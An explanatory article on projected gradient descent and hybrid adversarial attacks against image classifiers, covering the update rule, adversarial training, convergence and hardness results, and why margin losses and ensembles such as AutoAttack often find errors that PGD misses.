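# Why hybrid adversarial attacks often beat projected gradient descent

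## How PGD works and what a hybrid attack changes

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a procedure for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it "a canonical method" for producing them. Researchers use PGD mainly to test image classifiers, but they still regularly run it on newer systems. For example, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used it on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. A hybrid attack combines parts of two or more attacks, usually including PGD, and often finds errors that PGD alone misses.

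### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers, one per colour channel per pixel, usually between 0 and 1. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. If a photograph of a cat scores 6.1 for "cat" and 5.2 for "dog", the classifier outputs "cat". An attacker tries to change the pixels slightly so that another class scores highest.

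The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker can change the image. Without it the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of a dog. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an original image x as a valid image z, at a distance of at most ε from x, for which a wrong class gets the highest score.

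Work on PGD usually measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε. The attacker can still change every pixel by that much at once. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

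Changes that small can matter because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model. If the model multiplies n input numbers by weights of average size m, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. The cap on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the combined effect grows with n, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

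Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Defenders want to know the accuracy against the worst change the budget permits, but Carlini and colleagues note that computing this exactly is usually intractable. Any one attack therefore gives only an upper bound on that accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

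### The update, and one pixel worked by hand

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full access to the model and can compute gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to the image shows whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The attacker's real aim is a wrong answer, but cross-entropy is used as a proxy because correctness jumps between right and wrong and so has no useful gradient.

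Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the earliest attack in this line, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This single step is the best possible attack on a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the image moves. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore introduced the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps. After each step, it clips the result to within ε of the original image and recomputes the gradient. Mądry and colleagues (2018) recognised the repeated step as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool of constrained optimization. They started it from a random point and proposed it as a "universal" adversary among attacks that use only gradients.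 *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes PGD as identical to the basic iterative method except for that random start.

For the ℓ∞ norm, one step of PGD is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

- xₜ is the image after t steps, and x₀ is the starting point.
- y is the correct class and θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed during the attack.
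- L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image.
- sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0.
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection: it moves any number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

The loss goes up at each step, but the method is called "descent" because it treats the attack as descent on the negative of the loss. The projection is easy under ℓ∞ because it handles each pixel value separately. A value that began at v must end between v − ε and v + ε, and also between 0 and 1.

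For example, PGD might start at an original image in which one pixel has a value of 0.50. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314), the highest permitted value for that pixel is about 0.5314. In this example, the step size is 2/255 (about 0.0078) and the gradient at the pixel stays positive.

| Step | After adding α | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5078 | 0.5078 |
| 2 | 0.5157 | 0.5157 |
| 3 | 0.5235 | 0.5235 |
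| 4 | 0.5314 | 0.5314 |
| 5 | 0.5392 | 0.5314 |

Four steps bring the pixel to the edge, and the projection undoes the fifth. Further steps have no effect unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other pixels are moving too. The pixel then moves back to 0.5235. The steepness of the gradient doesn't affect the step size, so slopes of 0.001 and 1,000 both move the pixel by 2/255.

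Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with the same budget and step size, using seven steps. With a random start, seven steps are not always enough to cross the permitted range, because a pixel that starts at the bottom edge is 16/255 from the top and seven steps cover at most 14/255.

### Adversarial training

PGD is also half of the most widely used defence. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

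min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. The developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each image against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch.

Adversarial training has to use a strong enough attack, or the network may not resist stronger ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one kind of network on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, its error rate on one-step adversarial handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when the perturbation budget was large, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and had no robustness against PGD.

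Comparisons between attacks also become informative on adversarially trained models. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh measured 0.0% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of only 4/255, so a stronger attack could not have lowered the accuracy further.

### The choices hidden in the update

The formula looks like a single fixed method, but whoever runs it has to settle at least six things.

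| Choice | Usual setting in PGD | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | A margin loss, built on the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one |
| Starting point | A random point within the budget | The original image, or the endpoint of another attack |
| Step rule | One fixed step size | A step size that adjusts itself, as in Auto-PGD (APGD) |
| Direction | The sign of the current gradient | A mix of the current step and earlier ones (momentum) |
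| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 or ℓ0 |
| Restarts | One run | Many runs from different random points, keeping any success |

Restarts alone can lower the robust accuracy measured with PGD. On a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, robust accuracy was 93.2% after one 40-step run and 90.4% after twenty. With twenty runs of 100 steps each, it was 89.3%.

The direction of a PGD step depends on the norm. Tramèr and Boneh describe PGD as steepest descent, meaning that among all steps of unit length in the chosen norm, it takes the one that changes the loss fastest. Under ℓ∞, that step is the sign of the gradient. Under ℓ2, the straight-line distance, it is the gradient divided by its length. The steepest step can still be a poor choice. Under ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, it alters a single number, and Tramèr and Boneh found this so slow that they designed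 a variant that alters many at once.

The norm determines which images the attack may return, while the other five entries, such as the loss and the step rule, affect only how it searches.

### Three ways of mixing attacks

The first way is to swap components inside one attack. Sheatsley and colleagues broke well-known attacks into pieces much like those in the table and found them broadly compatible, so an attacker can add, omit or exchange them. In the original PGD paper, Mądry and colleagues had already tried such a swap, running PGD with the loss from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% robust accuracy after 30 steps of this hybrid, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD. The hybrid was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD, so combining components doesn't always improve an attack.

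Attacks can also run in sequence, each starting where the previous one ended. An attacker might run PGD on cross-entropy until it stalls, then switch to a margin loss. The limit ε still applies to the total change from the original image. If the second attack used the first one's endpoint as its reference instead, the combined change could reach twice the limit.

The third option is to run whole attacks side by side on the same image and count a success if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 60. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack, 70% under the second, and 40% under the two combined. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks, works this way, and *NERO-Net* (2026) notes that the public benchmark RobustBench has adopted it. An ensemble that includes a given PGD run can never do worse than that run,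 because it keeps every error the run found, but it may take several times as much compute. A sequence has the same guarantee only if it saves the successes of its earlier stages, and a component swap has no such guarantee.

"Hybrid attack" has another meaning in the literature. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) uses it for black-box attacks, where the attacker can send inputs to the target model but cannot see inside it. The method builds candidate examples on a substitute model and uses the ones that fail on the target as starting points for a search by repeated queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, keeps the name for attacks that combine substitute models with queries. In this setting, the attacker lacks information about the model and mainly needs to limit the number of queries. A white-box attacker already has the exact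 gradient, so combining methods helps for different reasons.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Search methods can be compared fairly only if they search the same set of images. Permitting more kinds of changes can raise the highest possible loss but can't lower it, whichever algorithm is used. An attack that may also rotate or recolour the image can therefore beat PGD even if its search method is no better.

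Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. It kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only 8.9% under rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. This is a serious weakness in the model, but it isn't evidence against PGD, because a rotated image typically differs from the original by far more than 4/255 at many pixels, and PGD isn't allowed to return such an image. Combining the two kinds of change also lowers accuracy. A second model, trained on both, kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose either noise or rotation for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a scaled-down amount of each.

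*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes a composite attack that changes an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another, along with adding ℓ∞ noise. Each kind of change has its own permitted range. The attack uses PGD to choose the amount of each colour change or rotation, taking sign-of-gradient steps and clipping the result to the range. It has a high success rate against models trained only for ℓ∞ noise, but it can choose from a much larger set of images than an ℓ∞ attack can, and it uses PGD for much of the search.

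Carlini and colleagues say that an attack on a defence must stay within the limits the defence claims to withstand, such as ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. They consider attacks outside those limits useful research, but such an attack "is not a break of the defense". Attacks should also be compared with each other under equal conditions. Suya, Suri and colleagues found that claims of beating earlier black-box methods often fail once the older methods are given the same access and information.

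Computing effort needs the same care, and counting steps is not enough to compare it, because one step may take one pass through the model or several. The benchmark *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) capped every attack at 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful changes found by any tested attack, with 100% for matching them all. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while a version in a popular software library scored about 26%. The library's version made five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller changes.

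## What has been proved about PGD and what has not

Nobody has proved that PGD is at least as strong as every other gradient-based search, so fair comparisons between attacks are still useful. PGD's reputation as the strongest gradient-only attack comes mainly from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. The existing theorems apply to simpler models than real classifiers, to a slightly different algorithm, or to a weaker goal than finding the worst permitted image.

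### The restart experiment

A neural network's loss usually has many local maxima within the perturbation budget. A local maximum is a point where no small permitted change raises the loss. The global maximum is the point with the highest loss in the whole permitted region. PGD climbs from its starting point, so its result could depend heavily on where it starts.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. They started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were in a narrow range with no outliers. The runs had reached different peaks, though, with endpoints far apart and in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped along the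 line between any two endpoints.

They called PGD "universal" because of this clustering, but their detailed claims are more careful. They "conjecture" that any other attack using only gradients of the loss "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They add that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima" with much higher loss, though they expect gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

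If one random start in a million led to a much higher loss, 100,000 runs would miss every such start about 90% of the time. The runs also all used the same search rule and loss function, so they measure how much PGD's results vary but not how those results compare with another method's.

A made-up loss shows that PGD runs can finish with similar losses and still all miss the maximum. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as MNIST images do, and the attacker may change each pixel by an amount d between −1 and 1. The loss is the sum of d² + 0.2d over all the pixels. Each pixel contributes 0.8 at d = −1 and 1.2 at d = 1, with a minimum between them at d = −0.1. PGD moves a pixel to 1 if it starts above −0.1 and to −1 if it starts below, so a random start sends about 55% of the pixels to the better edge and 45% to the worse one. The final loss averages about 800, and 100,000 runs would almost certainly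 all finish between 770 and 830. The highest possible loss is about 941, and a single run that starts from the unaltered image, with d = 0 everywhere, reaches it.

The endpoints in this example are also nearly at right angles, and the loss dips between them, much as in the real experiment. Real networks don't treat pixels separately, so the example is no evidence that PGD falls 15% short on them. But it shows that tightly clustered results can all be far from the best one, and that changing one component can produce a better result than 100,000 restarts.

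Mądry and colleagues also supported their conjecture by showing that networks trained against PGD resisted the other attacks they tried. On MNIST, however, a targeted attack, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class, was slightly stronger than ordinary PGD with the same settings. It left 92.7% robust accuracy after 40 steps from one start. Restarts also lowered this network's measured accuracy. A small difference in loss can be enough to turn a correct answer into an error.

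### Danskin's theorem and its correction

Adversarial training raises a separate theoretical problem. The developer wants to reduce the worst-case loss,

φ(θ) = max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

but the worst change δ can itself shift whenever the weights θ change. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, deals with this under certain conditions. The permitted changes must form a closed and bounded set, and the loss must have a gradient with respect to the weights that varies continuously. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

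∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The developer can therefore find the worst change, hold it fixed and compute the gradient as in ordinary training.

The theorem requires the exact global maximum, but PGD returns an approximate local one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason. Training on an inexact solution can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose there are only two permitted changes, with losses 2 + θ and 1 − θ, and θ is currently 0. The first change is worse, but if the attack finds the second, training increases θ to reduce the second loss, which increases the first. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that an inexact solution can also produce a gradient of zero, which stops training.

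Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this problem but argued that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so a training step at least reduces the loss on that adversarial example. They also noted that their networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, but expected training never to land exactly on one.

Their paper also contains a false corollary, which states that the gradient at any exact maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even if several changes tie for worst. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) corrected it in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Volkan Cevher (2023), a co-author of the correction, gives a one-line counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Let the weight be a single number x, and let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1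 to maximize xδ, so that the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0 every δ ties for worst, and a developer who picks δ = 1 gets a gradient of 1 and moves x below zero. This raises |x|, however small the step. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and wrongly concluded that it must fall when they move the other way.

The correction has had little practical effect so far. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that combines several adversarial examples to find a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, networks gained robustness faster early in training with this method than with PGD, but PGD training still did better on networks with two standard components, ReLU units and batch normalization. They write that current theory can't explain this. Danskin's theorem also assumes the worst change is already known, so applying it correctly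 would not make PGD a good way to find that change.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The strongest guarantee for the attack itself covers linear models, where a single sign step is optimal. A change δ adds the sum of wᵢδᵢ to the score, where wᵢ is the weight on input i, and each term is largest when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ. With weights 3, −1 and 0.5 and a budget ε of 0.1, the best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which adds 0.45.

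The guarantee covers one score or the gap between two scores. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine gaps between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score, and each gap may have a different best step.

For more general losses, the theorems concern stationary points. A point is stationary exactly when a gradient step followed by projection leaves it where it is, as *Projected Gradient Methods with Momentum* (2026) sets out. The theorems also assume that the function is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (2020) includes an explicit rate for minimizing a β-smooth function f with values between 0 and B over a convex region, using the full gradient and a step size of 1/β. Among the first T points that the method visits, at least one satisfies

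β · ‖Π[xₜ − (1/β)∇f(xₜ)] − xₜ‖₂ ≤ √(2βB/T).

The left side is zero at a stationary point, so it measures how far the search is from reaching one. An attacker can use the same result by setting f to B minus the loss. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. *Projected gradient methods for nonconvex and stochastic smooth optimization* (2024) describes this rate as well known.

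The theorem allows PGD to stop at a poor stationary point. In the made-up example above, all 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of edges are stationary, and only one is the global maximum. A stationary point can also be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Gradient masking, where a model's gradients are misleading, can also leave PGD at a point the model still classifies correctly. The theorem's smoothness assumption fails for most image classifiers because their ReLU units create kinks in the loss.

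Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that projected gradient ascent gets close to a true local maximum. This result is stronger but covers a narrower case, and its conditions differ from those of a typical PGD test in almost every respect. In the table, d is the number of input values, m is the number of hidden units and η is the step size.

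| | Deng and colleagues' theorem | Typical PGD test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers, softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU) | Many layers, often ReLU units |
| Weights | Random, before any training | Trained |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Budget | ℓ2, with ε below the order of 1/(log m)² | ℓ∞, often 8/255 |
| Step | Full gradient, with η below both ε² and the order of 1/(log m)² | Sign of the gradient, often 2/255 |
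| Width | m at least of the order of d^(5/2) | Usually far smaller |

The theorem also requires the network's output to stay at least a certain distance from the correct value throughout the permitted region. Under these conditions, the attack reaches the edge of the budget within O(1/η²) steps, with high probability, and ends within O(√η) of a local maximum. The proof shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the budget, so the search keeps moving outward, and that the edge has no saddle points where it could get stuck.

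For MNIST, the d^(5/2) in the width condition is about 17 million hidden units, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while the fully connected layer in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had only 1,024. Deng and colleagues also found that smaller input values make the local maxima cluster more tightly, which they offer as a partial explanation of the restart experiment. But their theorem doesn't establish which local maximum the search will reach, or how that maximum compares with the global one.

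### Why the gradient's sign matters

These convergence results assume the full gradient, but the usual ℓ∞ version of PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so the guarantees don't automatically apply to it. Cevher notes that most researchers who say they use PGD are actually running several steps of the fast gradient sign method.

One problem is that sign steps of fixed length can overshoot the minimum. Suppose a method minimizes x² with sign steps of length η, starting from x = η/2. It jumps to −η/2, then back to η/2, and never gets closer to zero. A full-gradient step would shrink as the slope flattened. According to *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021), sign descent generally fails to converge exactly on smooth, bowl-shaped functions that ordinary gradient descent minimizes quickly. For an attack, overshooting matters when the best value for a pixel lies inside the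 permitted range, because if the best value is at the edge, the projection stops the pixel there.

Smaller steps cure overshooting, but they don't always help. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, constructed functions on which sign steps fail for every choice of step sizes. One example is

f(x₁, x₂) = ½|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|,

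which has its minimum of 0 at the origin. At the point (1.5, 0.5) the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). A gradient step therefore lowers x₁ by three times as much as it raises x₂, and the sum of the two falls. The sign of the gradient is (1, −1), so a sign step changes both by the same amount and the sum stays at 2. As long as the sum is 2, the function can't drop below 1.

That function has kinks, as the loss of a ReLU network does. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that sign methods can converge under easier conditions, such as when the function is smooth and the gradient has little noise. They also propose a correction that scales the sign step by the average size of the gradient's entries, stores whatever the step left out, and adds it to the next one. They proved that the corrected method converges at the same rate as the full-gradient method for smooth functions without constraints. An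 attack has constraints, so this proof doesn't cover it directly.

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (December 2025), Tao, Long and colleagues describe sign PGD as a projected gradient method with a separate step size for each pixel. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so PGD in effect divides each pixel's gradient by its current magnitude. Because this scaling uses nothing from earlier steps, the usual convergence proofs don't apply, and Tao and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether the loss approaches its maximum.

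Tao and colleagues' own attack, AdaMI, uses only gradients, as PGD does, but it scales each pixel by a running average over past steps and also uses momentum. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 47.3% of questions about text in images before any attack, 22.1% after PGD and 18.5% after AdaMI. The convergence proof for AdaMI assumes that the loss is concave, meaning it has no separate peaks of different heights. Tao and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the permitted region is small, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks within regions of that kind.

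### Why no efficient attack can guarantee the worst case

No efficient algorithm, whether PGD or a better one, can find an adversarial example in every case where one exists unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The proof concerns reachability, the problem of deciding whether, for a given network and given linear limits on its inputs and outputs, any permitted input produces a permitted output. An attacker's problem has this form. The input limits keep each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1, and the output limit requires a particular wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. For CIFAR-10, the attacker has nine such problems per image, one for each wrong class.

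Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, and no one knows an efficient method that always solves it. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of units check the clauses. But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues had added a component to exclude these values, but it accepted everything between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with two ReLU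 units that together compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The network then has a suitable input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for reachability would solve every such puzzle quickly.

The other half of their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Fixing which ReLU units are active makes the network linear, so linear programming can solve the problem efficiently. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. The gradient describes only the combination at the current image, so PGD gets no direct information about a better region elsewhere.

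*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value. These worst-case results don't mean that any particular trained classifier is hard to attack, and they limit hybrid attacks as much as PGD.

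### Where another attack can do better

The first reason another attack can beat PGD is that PGD may stop at a local maximum when the permitted region contains a higher one. A different starting point can lead the search to a higher maximum, and momentum can carry it past a low one. The hardness result rules out a method that always succeeds efficiently, but one method can still succeed more often than another.

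The surrogate loss gives hybrid attacks a second way to beat PGD. The convergence theorems concern the value of the loss, but the attacker's goal is misclassification. The model can correctly classify the image at the global maximum of cross-entropy even when it misclassifies another image within the perturbation budget. Changing the loss can then expose the error even if the search is no better.

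The third is the limited number of steps. Convergence theorems describe how the search improves as the number of steps grows, but researchers often stop after 7 to 100. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST test, increasing a single run from 40 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. An attack that makes faster progress can therefore beat PGD at a fixed number of steps, even if PGD would eventually reach the same point.

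An attack that beats PGD does not contradict any theorem. It may not contradict the universality conjecture either, which is about how high a gradient method can push the loss. An attack that maximizes a different quantity can find more errors without reaching a higher cross-entropy.

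## Why the highest loss is not always an error

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example, because cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability. Whether the model errs also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues built an argument on this mismatch and derived an attack from it in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023).

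### Raising an upper bound

Cross-entropy works well for training because it limits the number of errors. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 (about 0.69) is at least 1 for every wrong answer and never below 0 for a right one. If the average of this scaled loss is 0.1, the error rate is at most 10%.

An attacker wants more errors, but cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the error, so maximizing it doesn't necessarily cause more of them. Robey and colleagues therefore argue that the developer and the attacker need different objectives. The developer can keep minimizing cross-entropy, but the attacker should maximize a quantity that is positive only when the model errs.

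Their example compares two images that an attacker might find for the same original. With ten classes, the model could give these probabilities:

| | Correct class | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.11 | 0.09 for one, 0.10 for each of the other eight | 2.21 | Right |
| Image B | 0.49 | 0.51 for one, 0 for the other eight | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects A, where the loss is three times as high as at B, and so misses the error at B. This problem gets worse with more classes, because the loss at A keeps growing as the probability spreads over them, while the loss at B stays near 0.7.

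*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) shows the same reversal on a real network, using two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. The model classifies the first version correctly at a loss of 1.196 but misclassifies the second at a lower loss of 1.057. A search that found the highest possible loss might still have succeeded on that image, because a third version could have a higher loss than either and also be misclassified.

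### What a loss value settles

Some loss values do settle whether the model errs. Suppose there are K classes.

If the model misclassifies an input, some wrong class has a higher probability than the correct one. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the correct class has a probability below 1/2, and the loss is above ln 2.

If the loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has a probability below 1/K. The wrong classes then average more than 1/K each, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the correct class, and the model misclassifies the input.

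A loss between ln 2 and ln K doesn't determine whether the model misclassifies an image. In this range, the probability of the correct class is between 1/K and 1/2. The model errs if it puts all the remaining probability on one wrong class, but not if it spreads it evenly over the wrong classes. For CIFAR-10, the range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and both images in the real pair have losses within it. For a model with 1,000 classes, it runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

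With two classes, ln 2 and ln K are equal, so there is no range of cross-entropy values in which an input could be classified either correctly or incorrectly. If any permitted input is misclassified, the one with the highest cross-entropy is too. So if PGD fails to find an error that exists on a two-class task, such as telling malicious software from harmless software, the cause must be the search or the arithmetic.

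### A maximum that the model gets right

Robey and colleagues also constructed a case in which the attacker can reach a misclassified input, but the reachable input with the highest loss is classified correctly. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and there are three classes. The correct class has the logit −x₂, and the wrong classes have −x₁ and x₁. The original input is (0, −1), which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker may move it a straight-line distance of up to 0.8.

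| Attacker maximizes | Best change | New logits | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Right |
| Third logit minus first | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The gradient of cross-entropy shows why. Croce and Hein give a formula for it, which one can rearrange as

∇CE = Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes i,

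where zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is its probability and y is the correct class. Each term pushes one wrong class up against the correct one, and the gradient adds the pushes together, weighted by probability. In this example, one wrong class pulls x₁ to the left and the other pulls it to the right with equal force. The pulls cancel, and the attack spends its whole budget on x₂. That brings both wrong classes closer to the correct one, but neither overtakes it.

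The example proves only that the failure is possible. The failure here also depends on the norm. If the attacker could change each input separately by up to 0.8, as under ℓ∞, the highest cross-entropy would be at a corner of the permitted square, where the model errs.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Cross-entropy also fails because of rounding. When a model is very confident, every pᵢ in the formula is close to zero, and so is the gradient. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign. But a computer rounds a small enough number to exactly zero, whose sign is also zero, so the pixel doesn't change.

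Multiplying all the logits by a large positive constant can make a probability round to zero without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose a photograph scores 6.1 for "cat" and 5.2 for "dog", which gives "dog" a sizeable probability. If the model multiplies every logit by 200, the gap grows from 0.9 to 180 and the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁷⁸. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero.

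An early defence called defensive distillation had this effect. It divides a network's logits by a constant, often 100, during training but not when the network is in use. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) added up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use logits directly, succeeded on every image.

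A simpler repair also worked in an earlier note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Carlini and Wagner shrank the logits by dividing them before computing probabilities, and made two other small changes to a standard attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of images. But the one-step fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the division, and they could not explain why.

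Croce and Hein found the same problem in a later CIFAR-10 defence, from 2019. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on it, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for what seems to be the same defence, which controls a network's "neural level sets". Its robust accuracy was 79.1% under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 40.1% when only the loss was changed, to a margin loss. The paper's own version of cross-entropy also gave 40.1%. It divides the logits by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep the gradient large, recomputing both at every step. The defence's apparent advantage therefore came almost entirely from the scale of its logits.

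Yu and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's weakness in general to rounding errors. On most of the CIFAR-10 models they tested, their rescaled loss lowered robust accuracy by one to three points compared with ordinary cross-entropy. But rescaling also changes the weights in the gradient. Larger logits concentrate the weight on the leading wrong class, and smaller ones spread it out. The improvement could therefore come from a better mix of classes, more accurate arithmetic, or both.

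Whether an attacker should multiply or divide the logits depends on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack on a defence that gives some training images more weight than others. The attacker multiplied the logits by ten.

### Margin losses

A margin loss replaces probabilities with a gap between logits. The usual form for PGD is

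CW = max over wrong classes i of zᵢ, minus z_y.

It bears the initials of Carlini and Wagner, whose original version was targeted. For a chosen class t, they minimized

max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ ),

where κ sets how far the target must lead before the attack stops trying to increase the lead. They set κ to 0 for their main attacks.

The CW loss is positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. If an attack finds the global maximum of this loss, it finds an error whenever one exists, which fixes the problem that Robey and colleagues identified. The CW loss also involves no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't vanish in the same way when the model is confident.

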